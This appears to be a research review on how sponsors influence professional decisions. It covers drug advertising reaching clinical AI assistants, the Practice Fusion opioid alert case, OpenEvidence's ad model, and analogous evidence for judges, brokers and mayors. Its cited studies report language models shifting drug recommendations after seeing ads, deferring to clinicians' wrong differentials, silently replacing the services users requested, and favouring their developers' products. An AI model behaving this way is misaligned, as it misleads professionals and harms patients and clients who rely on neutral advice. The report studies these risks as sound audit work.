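
In the first experiment, doctors gave the drug to more of the patients falsely labeled "highly sensitive". About 65% of that group would therefore have recovered, compared with 48% of the others, which made the labels look accurate. To discover the mistake, a doctor had to compare the two groups' recovery rates among only the patients who had received the drug. In the second experiment, doctors saw many patients recover after taking a useless drug and concluded that it worked. A real doctor who tries a promoted drug on patients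 likely to improve anyway could make the same mistake.

The task was much simpler than medical practice, with no patient histories or alternative drug. The study also had no group without AI labels, so a label from a colleague or a textbook might have had the same effect.

### Whether experience or explanations protect doctors

Experience gives only partial protection against wrong AI suggestions. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

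*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with breast-imaging cases, found a much stronger protective effect of training, with an odds ratio of 0.09, but it covered only about 20 residents at two levels of training. In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, doctors with an average of more than ten years of experience still followed the labels, much as members of the public had in an earlier version, so medical knowledge does not necessarily make someone good at noticing a machine's errors.

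Explaining a model's predictions has helped clinicians less than hoped. Jabbour and colleagues showed half their clinicians a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had relied on. With the accurate model, the heatmap raised the gain from 2.9 points to 4.4. With the biased model, the heatmap could reveal that the model was relying on something irrelevant, such as low bone density, but seeing it did not improve clinicians' performance.

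*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* describes a test in which doctors first saw a model's answer and then its reasoning. When the answer was biased, seeing the reasoning did not reduce the answer's effect on the doctors' own diagnoses. The confidence intervals run from about 6 to several thousand, so this is weak evidence about how large the effect is.

Doctors can also ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without access to a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had access to it missed most of its potential help. Participants in Qazi and colleagues' study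 were given recommendations prepared for each case, which may have made the advice easier to follow. An assistant that shows doctors its answer automatically could influence them much more than a chatbot they have to open in another window.

Doctors can also influence the AI. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, simulated conversations about 61 published cases with 21 versions of eight models. When the simulated doctor's list of possible diagnoses left out the correct one, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average, and GPT-4o 29.8 points less often. If a doctor already favors a promoted drug, an AI model could similarly go along with that preference, and the doctor could mistake its agreement for a second opinion.

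### The trial that is missing

No published trial appears to have tested how working professionals respond to AI that serves a sponsor and tailors its advice to each person. The closest studies cover only part of this. In the study of book readers, the model promoted products, but participants were choosing for themselves and had little at stake. The study of clinicians did involve professional judgment, but the faulty advice served no sponsor and the researchers did not tailor it to the individual.

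Drug companies could influence doctors through an assistant more than the faulty-advice results show. A company seldom needs a doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis; it needs the doctor to choose its drug from several reasonable ones, which a knowledgeable doctor has less reason to resist. Doctors who know that a sponsor pays for the assistant may be more wary, but the labelled book chat suggests that a warning would not remove most of the effect.

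A hospital could test this fairly safely with drugs that its own experts consider interchangeable. For each new patient, the assistant would randomly pick one of the drugs to describe more fully and relate to the patient's case, and the hospital would compare the resulting prescriptions. Varying how much the assistant knew about each doctor would show whether tailoring increased the effect.

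## Commercial influence inside the software professionals use

Drug companies have already paid to influence doctors through software that offered clinical advice. The best-documented case is Practice Fusion, whose electronic health record software gave doctors advice through simple automatic alerts while they treated patients. In 2020 the company agreed to pay $145 million to resolve US criminal and civil investigations, and it admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid maker. Chatbots now give doctors much fuller advice than those alerts did, and one of the most popular also earns its money from drug advertising.

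### The alert an opioid maker paid for

Dorsey (2020), a law firm that analysed the settlement, notes that Practice Fusion supported itself through drug advertising rather than by selling software. Less visibly, drug companies also paid it for a say in its clinical decision support alerts, which compare a patient's record with preset criteria and show the doctor advice if they match.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, Practice Fusion asked the opioid company for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would cause doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. It promised a favorable return on the investment from the extra prescriptions. The opioid company's marketing department provided the money and helped design the alert. According to Dorsey, the pain alerts were inconsistent with guidelines from the US Centers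 for Disease Control and Prevention.

The department also alleged that Practice Fusion made 13 other deals for sponsored alerts. Drug companies could choose the guidelines behind an alert, set the criteria that triggered it and sometimes draft its wording. The criteria can matter as much as the wording. Suppose that each month 100 of a clinic's patients rate their pain at eight or more out of ten, and 400 rate it at five or more. Lowering the threshold from eight to five would quadruple the number of alerts without changing the advice. A doctor reading the alert could not tell who had chosen the threshold.

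A sponsored alert has some advantages over a sales visit. Carey and colleagues estimated that a visit with a meal costs $213, so $1 million would pay for about 4,700 visits. An alert can appear any number of times for a fixed fee, and it appears while the doctor is deciding what to do. The effect of a visit fades over months, but an alert can reappear with the next suitable patient. However, doctors may learn to dismiss a message they see constantly.

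It is unclear how much the opioid alert changed prescribing. The department's announcement does not give the number of times the alert appeared. It states only that doctors wrote "numerous prescriptions" between 2014 and 2019 after receiving alerts that drug companies had helped design.

Even an exact count of those prescriptions would not measure the alert's effect, because doctors might have written some of them anyway. If doctors prescribed an extended-release opioid to 30 of every 1,000 patients after seeing the alert, and would have prescribed it to 25 without the alert, then the alert caused five prescriptions per 1,000 patients. Practice Fusion's promise of a good return is weak evidence of the effect, since the company was trying to sell the alert.

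The size of the settlement is no better as a guide, because it also covered claims unrelated to drug promotion. About $26 million was for criminal fines and forfeiture, and $118.6 million was for civil claims, including allegations that Practice Fusion had misrepresented its software's capabilities to get it certified. The company admitted the opioid scheme under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors postpone the case as long as the company keeps to the terms. The agreement required an independent organization to approve any future sponsored alert. The claims about the other 13 deals remained allegations.

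The case is therefore good evidence that a drug company will pay for influence over clinical software and that a software company will sell it, though it provides little evidence of how well such influence works.

### A free chatbot that advertisers pay for

OpenEvidence has some of the same features, though nobody has shown that its advertisers influence its advice. Doctors can ask it a medical question or enter a patient's symptoms, and it answers with a summary that links to research articles. Open Pharma's *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual* lists the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the JAMA Network and the Cochrane Database among the sources OpenEvidence was trained on.

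OpenEvidence says about 65% of US doctors used it in almost 27 million clinical encounters in April 2026, according to an NBC News report quoted in beSpacific's *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*. The Miami Herald's *Have a thorny medical question?*, a reprinted New York Times story from June 2026, cites an outside survey of 1,000 physicians from 2025 in which 45% used the app, nearly three times the share who used ChatGPT. Use was growing quickly, so both figures could be right.

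Doctors mostly adopted OpenEvidence on their own. Executives at the Mount Sinai health system learned in a meeting with the company that a third of their 9,000 doctors were already regular users. A sales representative has to get past a receptionist to reach a doctor, but these doctors seek out the software themselves, usually with a particular patient in mind.

Some doctors see an advertisement, often from a drug company, during the roughly five seconds they wait for OpenEvidence to answer. OpenEvidence told the Times that it shows advertisements on 5% of questions. It also reported 30 million questions and consultations in one month, which would mean about 1.5 million with advertising. A doctor who asked 40 questions a month would see advertising on about two of them. That is close to the monthly number of sales visits per drug received by the doctors Mizik and Jacobson studied, although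 the two advertisements could easily be for different drugs.

A five-second advertisement can't teach a doctor much, but it could serve as a reminder. Marquardt and Ryan found that visits had larger effects on doctors who already knew the drug, which suggests that reminders may be worth paying for. No public study appears to have measured whether OpenEvidence's advertisements change prescribing.

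OpenEvidence has room to sell more advertising. Investors valued the company at $3.5 billion in July 2025 and $12 billion in January 2026, and *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* (Stenlund, 2026) reports a valuation of $15 billion by October 2026. Investors paying such prices expect revenue to grow. Some of that growth could come from other products, and Gizmodo describes advertising as the company's source of revenue only "for now".

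Competitors have attacked the advertising model. EBSCO's *Are physicians easy prey?* cites the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which says that best practice prohibits selling advertisements to run beside editorial content on the same product. EBSCO contends that some AI tools for clinicians do this. Heidi, which makes AI software for clinicians, promises in *Clinical advice is not for sale* that it will never carry advertising for medicines or devices. Both companies would gain if doctors distrusted free tools, but the editors' rule predates this competition and addresses the same problem, which is that a doctor who sees a drug's advertisement next to an article about the drug may have trouble separating the two.

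Advertising is also coming to general chatbots. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it intended to introduce advertisements in ChatGPT, according to Jeannot (2026) in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude*. This plan is not evidence that ChatGPT shows drug advertisements beside medical answers, but if it did, both patients and doctors would see them. Crossman, Weng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Advertising and large language models* that advertising through language models could affect patients' choices. A patient might then ask the doctor for a drug by name.

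### Whether advertisers can reach the answers

OpenEvidence (2024) states in its advertising policy, last updated in August 2024, that its advertising and answer systems are "fully unconnected" and that advertisers can never influence the answers. It also promises to mark advertisements clearly.

The policy rules out what *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) calls generative advertisements, which are AI responses that depend on both the user's question and information from a sponsor. Suppose a doctor asks which blood thinner to give a patient with poor kidney function. A banner for one blood thinner above an unchanged answer is ordinary advertising. If the software gives the model the sponsor's material and the model then discusses that drug first and at greater length, the answer is a generative advertisement. The doctor could ignore the banner, but in the second case would have no unsponsored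 answer to compare with the sponsored one.

Outside tests of OpenEvidence have looked at accuracy rather than commercial influence. The Times story reports that several studies, including one by Mayo Clinic researchers, found its answers generally accurate and based on evidence, though not flawless. The Mayo study may not be fully independent. According to datadrivenmed's *OpenEvidence Assessment*, OpenEvidence graduated from a Mayo Clinic accelerator program that still has a stake in the company, which would give the clinic a financial interest in the results.

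Even a fully independent study of accuracy would not show whether the answers favor sponsors. If two drugs were equally good for each of 100 questions, a tool that always recommended the sponsor's drug would get all 100 right, and so would a tool that chose between them at random. Popularity does not show whether a tool is neutral either. OpenEvidence (2026) announced that physicians in a Stanford-Harvard study chose its tool over all other AI chatbots combined, but doctors can prefer a tool without knowing whether it favors sponsors.

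Checking for favoritism requires comparing answers to the same question with and without advertising, and the comparison should use the product that doctors actually see. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), a study of AI shopping advice, tested 117 real requests for product recommendations on the public versions of ChatGPT and Gemini and on the programming interfaces that software developers use. It argues that testing only the interfaces may miss what a company's finished product does, because consumers don't normally seek recommendations through them. Testing only the standard model behind a medical chatbot would have the same problem, because the chatbot's maker can add its own instructions, search tools and sponsored material.

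No published comparison of this kind appears to exist for OpenEvidence. Its claim of separation may well be true, but outsiders have only the company's word for it.

### How an advertisement changes a model's answer

The Mount Sinai experiment, published by Omar and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026, shows what could happen if advertisements did reach a model. The researchers tested 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, as available in February 2026. In the main experiment, a model chose among four drugs for each of 33 cases. The advertisement described the product but did not ask the model to recommend it.

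The team analyzed 258,559 responses, or more than 650 for each pairing of a model with a case. They repeated each case because a model can give different answers to the same question. With that many responses, the overall rise in the share choosing the advertised drug, from 35% to 47.6%, is unlikely to be due to chance. But repeating the same 33 cases does not show how models would behave on others, so the number of cases limits the study more than the number of responses does.

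A model picking at random among four drugs would choose the advertised one 25% of the time. The models chose it 35% of the time without the advertisement, so they already favored these drugs somewhat.

The average hides large differences between developers, which Jeannot reports:

| Models | Rise in choosing the advertised drug |
|---|---|
| Google's three Gemini models | More than 20 percentage points |
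| OpenAI's models | 3 to 18 percentage points |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | No clear effect |

These differences suggest that language models' susceptibility to advertising is avoidable. They also mean that a hospital could reduce the risk by choosing its model carefully, while a company selling sponsored answers could pick a model that is easier to influence. The developers have had months to change their models since February, so the ranking may no longer hold.

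In the book experiment, by contrast, the researchers told the five models to persuade, and the models did not differ significantly in how well they promoted sponsored titles. A model that ignores an advertisement in its input might still follow a direct instruction from the company running the assistant, so resistance in the Mount Sinai test does not guarantee neutral advice from a sponsored product.

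Two of the four complete reversals, from 0% to 100%, involved dapagliflozin for patients with heart failure. Most of the effect came from smaller shifts.

The researchers also asked the models for free-text answers explaining their choices. Answers recommending the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's claims, compared with 19.4% for other answers. Part of that gap is to be expected, because a recommendation and an advertisement for the same drug will both mention its benefits. The models' stated confidence did not change, so it could not be used to detect the advertisement's influence.

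Overall, 29.9% of these answers mentioned the advertisement. The share ranged from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6, which the advertisement did not clearly influence. A doctor could not judge whether an answer was biased by whether it mentioned the advertisement.

Jeannot advises doctors to ask a model what the alternatives are and why it recommends one over the others. This should help if the model has no clinical reason to offer, but it may not help much if the model answers with claims from the advertisement, each of which could be accurate.

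Shryock reports that the advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations for unsupported supplements or for clearly inferior drugs. This is reassuring about the immediate danger to patients, but a shift from one suitable drug to another can still cost patients and insurers a great deal.

The headline figure comes from a narrow experiment. The researchers put the advertisement directly into the text the model read, which a product that keeps ads on a separate part of the screen would not do. Each conversation contained one advertisement and one question, while a real user might see many advertisements over months. The researchers did not test OpenEvidence or any other specialized medical tool.

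They also did not measure prescriptions, so how often changed advice leads to a changed prescription is unknown. If it did so half the time, changing the advice for 12 more patients in every 100 would put six more of them on the sponsor's drug.

Advertisements could still reach a model without a company planning it. An assistant that searches the web might read a page that contains drug advertising, or an earlier advertisement might remain in a long conversation. The Mount Sinai team recommends that developers keep promotional material separate from clinical advice and disclose when a model has received any. It also recommends testing models with and without promotional content. This is a form of paired testing, an audit method that keeps everything else about a question the same.

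### Brands that models already favor

A model without advertisements may still favor some products. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Health* in which five leading models strongly favored particular drug products over alternatives with the same active ingredient. The models' choices were associated with how well known a product was and how visible online, and often differed from what doctors prescribed. In a simulation, following the models' choices substantially increased drug costs.

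The alternatives contained the same active ingredient, so a difference in effectiveness is unlikely to explain the preference. A plausible cause is that models learn from text in which famous brands appear more often, some of it written because of past marketing. The association alone doesn't prove this. If it is right, a company could influence a model's advice by making its brand more prominent online, without paying the developer or advertising in a chatbot.

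*Advertising in AI systems* describes a related possibility, paid visibility, in which commercial deals lead an AI system to draw on some sources more than others. Medical tools depend heavily on their sources. OpenEvidence's partners are respected journals and guideline publishers, which is much better than relying on the open web, but drug companies pay for some of the research in medical journals. Open Pharma's article discusses how OpenEvidence could affect the communication of company-sponsored research. Such research can be sound and useful to doctors, but it also gives a company a legitimate way to influence the sources a chatbot uses, even if the advertising system is completely separate.

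Evidence that models favor the companies that made them is stronger outside medicine. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* reviews studies from several fields. In one, seven models writing computer code systematically preferred certain service providers and sometimes replaced the service a user had asked for without saying so. In another, models recommending AI products ranked those connected to their own developer about 0.2 positions higher than test scores justified, a small advantage equivalent to moving up one place in every five rankings.

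The same review found only two studies of commercial influence or repeated brand selection in consumer health, and neither showed systematic commercial steering. Two studies are too few to rule it out, but they are a reason not to assume that the bias found in code or product rankings is as strong in medical advice. The Mount Sinai result is more relevant because it involved real drugs and patient cases, though an artificial setup produced the effect.

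### From a separate app to the patient's record

Practice Fusion's alerts had an advantage over a chatbot in a separate browser window because they could use the patient's record. OpenEvidence is now moving into the same kind of software. The University of Texas Medical Branch added it to its record system in March 2026, and UTMB (2026) reports strong growth since then in the number of clinicians using it and the number of questions they ask. Mount Sinai also announced a link to OpenEvidence from its patient records in March, but did not give it access to patient data. Nicholas Gavin, Mount Sinai's chief clinical innovation officer, told the Times that such access could come later, after rigorous testing.

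On December 3, 2026, OpenEvidence made integration with patient record systems free for US hospitals (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). The software can use details from a patient's record, such as several years of blood pressure readings (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System*). Six months after launch at Cedars-Sinai, a health system in Los Angeles, more than 60% of questions used information from the record.

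This information should make the answers better. A doctor who asks about blood pressure drugs without mentioning a patient's earlier readings may get general advice, while software with access to those readings can tailor its advice to the patient. The doctor also doesn't have to type in the patient's history.

The same information would be valuable to an advertiser. A drug company that now pays to reach cardiologists could pay to reach one just as they are treating a patient whose blood pressure remains high on an older drug. Similar criteria triggered Practice Fusion's alerts, although a labeled advertisement would be far more open than those secretly sponsored alerts. OpenEvidence offers hospitals a Business Associate Agreement, the contract that US privacy law requires when an outside company handles patient data on a hospital's behalf. It restricts how the company can use the data, but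 it does not by itself make the advice neutral.

Pennic's article does not mention whether the integrated version will carry advertisements. Hospitals pay no license or integration fees for it, so its revenue must come from another source. Before installing it, a hospital could ask whether advertisers can target doctors by specialty, question or patient, and whether any sponsored text can enter the model's input. It could also log the advertisements and answers each doctor saw and match them to the prescriptions in the same system. If the hospital turned on advertising for a random half of its doctors, it could measure the advertisements' effect on prescribing, which the public record of the Practice Fusion case does not show.

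## Whether the evidence carries over to judges, advisers and officials

Outsiders want to influence other experts too, but four features make prescribing unusually easy to influence and to measure. A doctor makes similar choices hundreds of times a year, so even a small change shows up in the records, and a company can see which approach worked. Several drugs often suit the same patient, so the doctor has little reason to resist switching. Insurers pay much of the bill. Doctors rarely find out that another drug would have worked better, because a patient usually takes only one of them and may improve anyway.

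Other professions share some of these features. Judges decide many cases but seldom learn that a ruling was a mistake. Brokers choose among similar products and spend the client's money. Mayors spend taxpayers' money but may decide on a given policy only once. Researchers have measured outside influence on all three.

### Judges who took an economics course

From 1976 to 1998, the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges ran a two-week economics course for US federal judges. Pro-business foundations and corporations provided much of the funding. The institute paid all expenses at a beachside hotel and invited the judges' families. Lecturers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. By 1990, about 40% of federal judges had attended.

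*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) compared each judge's decisions before and after the course with those of judges who attended in other years. The organizers admitted judges in order of application, and for roughly the first decade the course had more applicants than places, so the year a judge attended depended partly on luck. Courts also assign cases more or less at random, so judges who had taken the course should have heard cases similar to their colleagues'. The data covered about 200,000 appeals court cases and a million criminal sentences.

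After the course, appeals judges voted against federal labor and environmental agencies about 16 percentage points more often, and their opinions used more economic language. Trial judges became about 6 points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. The increase was 8 points for non-drug crimes, but a statistically insignificant 4 points for drug crimes. That difference fits the teaching, since Friedman usually opened his lectures with the case for legalizing recreational drugs.

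These shifts are larger than most estimates for a sales visit, but two weeks of teaching involves far more contact than a few minutes in a corridor. There are also two reasons to doubt the result on agencies. In some versions of the analysis, judges' votes had begun to change before they took the course, so some may have signed up because their views were already shifting. The result also disappears if judges with more cases count for more, though the sentencing result does not. The comparison covers only judges who chose to attend, and only the first few years afterwards. Some of the effect may come from later mailings, workshops and contacts.

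Estimates of the course's effect on a broader measure, the share of conservative votes in labor and regulation cases, range from 5 to 30 percentage points. Ash and colleagues used the lowest estimate to calculate a persuasion rate, the share of votes open to change that did change. Judges had voted conservatively 46% of the time before the course, so 54% of votes could move in that direction. The persuasion rate is therefore 5/54, or about 9%, close to the 11.6% that an earlier study estimated for the effect of Fox News on Republican voting.

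Henry Manne, the institute's founder, asked eleven corporations for $10,000 each in a pitch that stressed antitrust law, and ten soon paid. It is unclear whether these sponsors got what they paid for, because the study had only about 100 antitrust cases to analyze.

Whether the course harmed anyone depends partly on one's view of the law. Some defendants went to prison who otherwise would not have, which is a serious harm unless imprisoning more people deterred enough crime. But an earlier study found that parties were less likely to appeal antitrust decisions by judges with economics training, so the course may have improved some rulings.

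Judging is most like prescribing when the law would support either outcome. One appeals judge wrote that the course gave him "a principled basis for deciding close cases". A sponsor who supplies that basis does not need to ask for any particular ruling. The Supreme Court reviews fewer than 1% of appeals court decisions, so a judge who applies the new approach badly may never be corrected.

### Brokers and pension advisers paid by commission

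Commissions influence advisers more directly, because the adviser earns money only if the client buys. Egan, Ge and Tang (2022), in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, studied variable annuities, retirement products that insurers sell through brokers. They found that sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to investors'.

Brokers' commissions on annuities ranged from nothing to more than 10% of the client's payment. A broker choosing between two $100,000 annuities would earn $5,000 more from one with a 7% commission than from one with a 2% commission. Doctors' meals are worth far less and do not depend on a later prescription, so the annuity results are weak evidence about small gifts. But they do show clear harm to clients. Egan and colleagues found that brokers earned more for selling annuities with higher expenses and more complaints.

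A proposed US rule gave some evidence of what happens when this influence weakens. In April 2015 the Department of Labor proposed a fiduciary standard for retirement accounts, which would have required brokers to put the client's interests first. Between the first quarters of 2015 and 2016, sales of high-expense variable annuities fell by 52%. Sales of all variable annuities fell by 19%, from $32 billion to $26 billion, according to InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities*. A general drop in demand would not easily explain the difference. But insurers also offered more low-expense annuities, so the brokers' advice was not the only thing that changed. A court struck the rule down in 2018, but Egan and colleagues estimate that investors ended up better off.

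Chile provides a cleaner comparison. Alcalde and Vial (2020), in *Intermediary Commissions in a Regulated Market with Heterogeneous Customers*, studied retirees choosing between an annuity and gradual withdrawals from their savings. Many used an independent adviser or an insurer's sales agent. At first, both earned 2.5% of the client's savings if the client chose an annuity and nothing if the client chose withdrawals. The regulator cut the annuity commission to 2% in November 2008. In April 2009 it gave independent advisers, but not sales agents, a 1.2% commission for withdrawals.

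The extra reward for recommending an annuity fell from 2.5 points to 2 for both groups, and then to 0.8 for independent advisers alone. Annuities lost market share among the advisers' clients after both changes, but among the agents' clients only after the first. If retirees had lost interest in annuities, the agents' clients should also have bought fewer after the second change. Some retirees also switched intermediaries or stopped using one, which may explain part of the shift. Clients paid these commissions openly, so the influence did not depend on secrecy.

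### Mayors who heard about research

Information alone can change what officials do. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports a field experiment with 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a national convention. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. The mayors received no payment and gave up time they could have spent meeting other politicians.

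About 38% of the invited mayors attended. Attending involved less than an hour of contact, but 15 to 24 months later it had raised the probability that a town sent such letters by 10 percentage points. In the control group, 32% of towns sent them. Because most invited mayors stayed away, an invitation raised the probability by only about 3.8 points (0.38 × 10).

The mayors may not have responded to the evidence itself. The session could have reminded them that unpaid taxes were a problem, or they might have followed the same people's recommendation without seeing any evidence. The letters were also cheap and easy to send, and a session promoting an expensive program might have achieved much less.

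Another experiment by Hjort and colleagues tested how 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, responded to studies of early childhood programs. On average, the officials changed their estimates of a program's effect after learning a study's result, though about a quarter did not. They gave more weight to large studies, but they gave studies from developing countries no more weight than studies from the United States.

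The research on reminder letters was sound, and nothing suggests that the session harmed taxpayers. But a lobbyist could exploit the same openness by presenting only the large, genuine studies that favored a client. This would resemble a drug representative's selective use of journal reprints, but without a free meal.

### AI advice to judges and caseworkers

Courts were using software to advise judges long before chatbots. In the United States, risk scores estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research and concluded that such tools had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

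In the first randomized field trial (sample of 1,891), judges who saw a recommendation followed it 70% of the time, but their error rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from the control group's. Judges would have made many of the same decisions anyway, so the 70% does not measure how often the recommendations changed their decisions.

The effect of these scores appears much weaker than that of faulty AI advice in some trials with clinicians. Judges may know things that the score leaves out, and a score comes without the supporting arguments a chatbot can give. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite a study of sentencing in Virginia in which familiarity did not make judges more compliant, and the influence of the recommendations declined over time.

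A judge who releases a defendant on bail may later hear that the defendant committed a new crime, but nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. If a tool wrongly favored jail, judges would therefore rarely be able to detect its mistakes.

Chatbots can influence more of a judge's work. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and a library of Pakistani law, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The control group took only the general course. Judges trained on the tool sent it about 212 prompts each, compared with 25 for those who had it without that training.

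Districts with more of the trained judges resolved more cases, with an increase of 1,848 a year, or 6.3%, at the median level of exposure. Appeals did not become more common, which is some evidence that the extra decisions were not careless. But the study covered only appeals within the trial courts, over about nine months, because reversals by higher courts take years. Appeals would also be a poor test for steering, since a slanted but legally defensible ruling gives the loser little to challenge.

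The study did not involve steering anyone, but it shows where steering could occur. JudgeGPT had standing instructions that judges could neither see nor change. These were harmless, but a sponsor who controlled such instructions could tell a model which arguments to favor. In nearly 60% of prompts, judges asked for information. In roughly a fifth, they gave the model more substantive work, such as assessing the right decision or writing an order with little input from them.

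In a survey of judges reported by PYMNTS, a business news site, 30% named legal research as their main use of AI. A fifth said their chambers formally banned AI, and more than 45% had received no training on it from court administrators.

Benefits caseworkers have a different problem, because eligibility questions usually have a correct answer that is hard to find. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave caseworkers at nonprofit organizations chatbot suggestions of varying accuracy. Caseworkers without suggestions answered 49% of questions correctly. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that a chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%. If that is a relative increase from 49%, accuracy rose to about 69%.

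The largest gains were in the most difficult client scenarios. Caseworkers probably knew least about these scenarios, so they would also have been least able to spot a wrong answer. If a caseworker wrongly told a client not to apply for food assistance, the client could miss out on it without either of them discovering the mistake.

### Where prescribing is a poor guide

The ratings below are rough, but no other profession matches prescribing on every feature.

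| Decision | Many similar choices | Close substitutes | Who bears the cost | Feedback on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors prescribing drugs | Yes | Often | Insurers and patients | Weak |
| Judges setting bail or sentences | Yes | In close cases | Defendants and the public | Weak, especially after jailing |
| Appeals judges ruling on regulation | Many, but they vary | In close cases | Litigants and the public | Weak, since few rulings are reviewed |
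| Brokers recommending annuities | Yes | Often | Clients | Slow |
| Mayors adopting policies | Few | Sometimes | Taxpayers | Weak without an evaluation |
| Caseworkers advising on benefits | Yes | Rarely | Clients and the government | Partial |

Selling annuities is the closest match to drug marketing, although brokers receive much larger sums than doctors. Evidence from prescribing is least reliable as a guide to rare decisions. If a sales pitch raises the chance of a favorable choice by 5 percentage points, it produces about 50 extra prescriptions per 1,000 patients, and the company can see the result and improve the pitch. For a single decision on a merger or a power plant, nobody could tell whether the same pitch had worked. But a decision worth billions would justify far more effort to influence it than any prescription would, so the effect could be larger.

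In adversarial proceedings, if one side's lawyer uses an AI tool that leaves out an unfavorable precedent, the other side has a strong incentive to point it out. Prescribing lacks this safeguard because nobody argues for the rival drug while a doctor writes a prescription. The safeguard also fails in court if the judge consults a chatbot privately and neither side sees the answer.

Group decisions can weaken or strengthen influence. Suppose three appeals judges vote independently, and each has a 40% chance of voting against an agency. The agency loses 35% of its cases. If a course raises one judge's chance to 56%, the agency loses 43%, so a 16-point change in one judge moves the outcome by only 8 points. But if all three judges rely on the same slanted assistant and each moves to 56%, the agency loses 59% of its cases, 24 points more than at the start. Real judges discuss cases before they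 vote, which could reduce this effect if one notices the slant, or increase it if they reassure one another.

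## Estimating how far AI could shift decisions

No study has measured how much sponsored AI changes professional decisions, even for doctors' prescribing, which is better documented than judges' rulings or brokers' advice. An estimate therefore has to combine results from several studies with assumptions. One approach treats AI as an automated sales representative and uses the measured effect of human representatives. Another traces how a change in an advice tool's recommendations would affect what doctors prescribe.

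### An automated sales representative

The formula for the first approach is

extra decisions = professionals × decisions each × baseline share × relative effect × share reached

The baseline share is how often professionals already choose the sponsor's option. The relative effect is the percentage by which contact raises that share among the professionals it reaches. Suppose 1,000 doctors each write 200 prescriptions a year for some class of drug and choose the sponsor's drug 20% of the time, or 40 times each.

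| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1,000 | Chosen for the example |
| Prescriptions in the class per doctor | 200 a year | Assumed |
| Baseline share | 20% | Assumed |
| Relative effect | 4% | Measured for visits with meals, assumed for AI |
| Share of doctors reached | 30% or 90% | Assumed |

At 30% reach, the result is 1,000 × 200 × 0.20 × 0.04 × 0.30 = 480 extra prescriptions a year. At 90% reach, it is 1,440. The doctors were already writing 40,000 prescriptions for the drug, so these are increases of 1.2% and 3.6%.

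Forty prescriptions a year is realistic. Chicago Booth's *Marketing Prescription Drugs* describes a random sample of 1,000 doctors who averaged five new prescriptions a month for one drug, or 60 a year. Using 60 instead of 40, the two results would be 720 and 2,160.

The 4% is less certain. It is the low end of the range for doctors who start accepting meals from a company, and it measures spending, which can rise faster than the number of patients. Carey, Lieber and Miller found 7.6% more spending but only 1.8% more patients. A 1.8% effect at 30% reach would produce 216 extra prescriptions.

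Reaching three times as many doctors triples the result only if the newly reached doctors respond as strongly as the first ones. Companies already choose whom to visit, so the doctors they leave out may be harder to influence. In Grennan and colleagues' study of statins, meals raised prescribing by 54% among the cardiologists companies targeted and by 8% among those they avoided. If the 600 extra doctors responded only 8/54 as strongly as the first 300, they would add 142 prescriptions instead of 960, bringing the total to 622.

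### From a tool's advice to a prescription

The formula for an advice tool is

change in decisions = change in the tool's advice × share of decisions that consult it × pass-through rate

In the Mount Sinai experiment, an advertisement made models choose the advertised drug 12.6 percentage points more often. If we assume that doctors consult such a tool for 30% of the relevant prescriptions, and that 25% of the changes in its advice change what they prescribe, prescribing would shift by 12.6 × 0.30 × 0.25, or about 0.95 percentage points. That is 2.7% of the 35% baseline.

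The models chose the drug 35% of the time without an advertisement, but doctors may choose it more or less often. If doctors chose it 20% of the time, the same 0.95 percentage point increase would be a 4.7% relative increase.

Some recent experiments help estimate the pass-through rate. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 US critical care doctors to choose a combination of fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure in up to six difficult written cases. Without AI, the doctors chose the plan the AI model favored 8.0% of the time. When the model recommended that plan, they chose it 26.8% of the time. The recommendation therefore shifted about a fifth of the decisions that would otherwise have differed from the model's plan.

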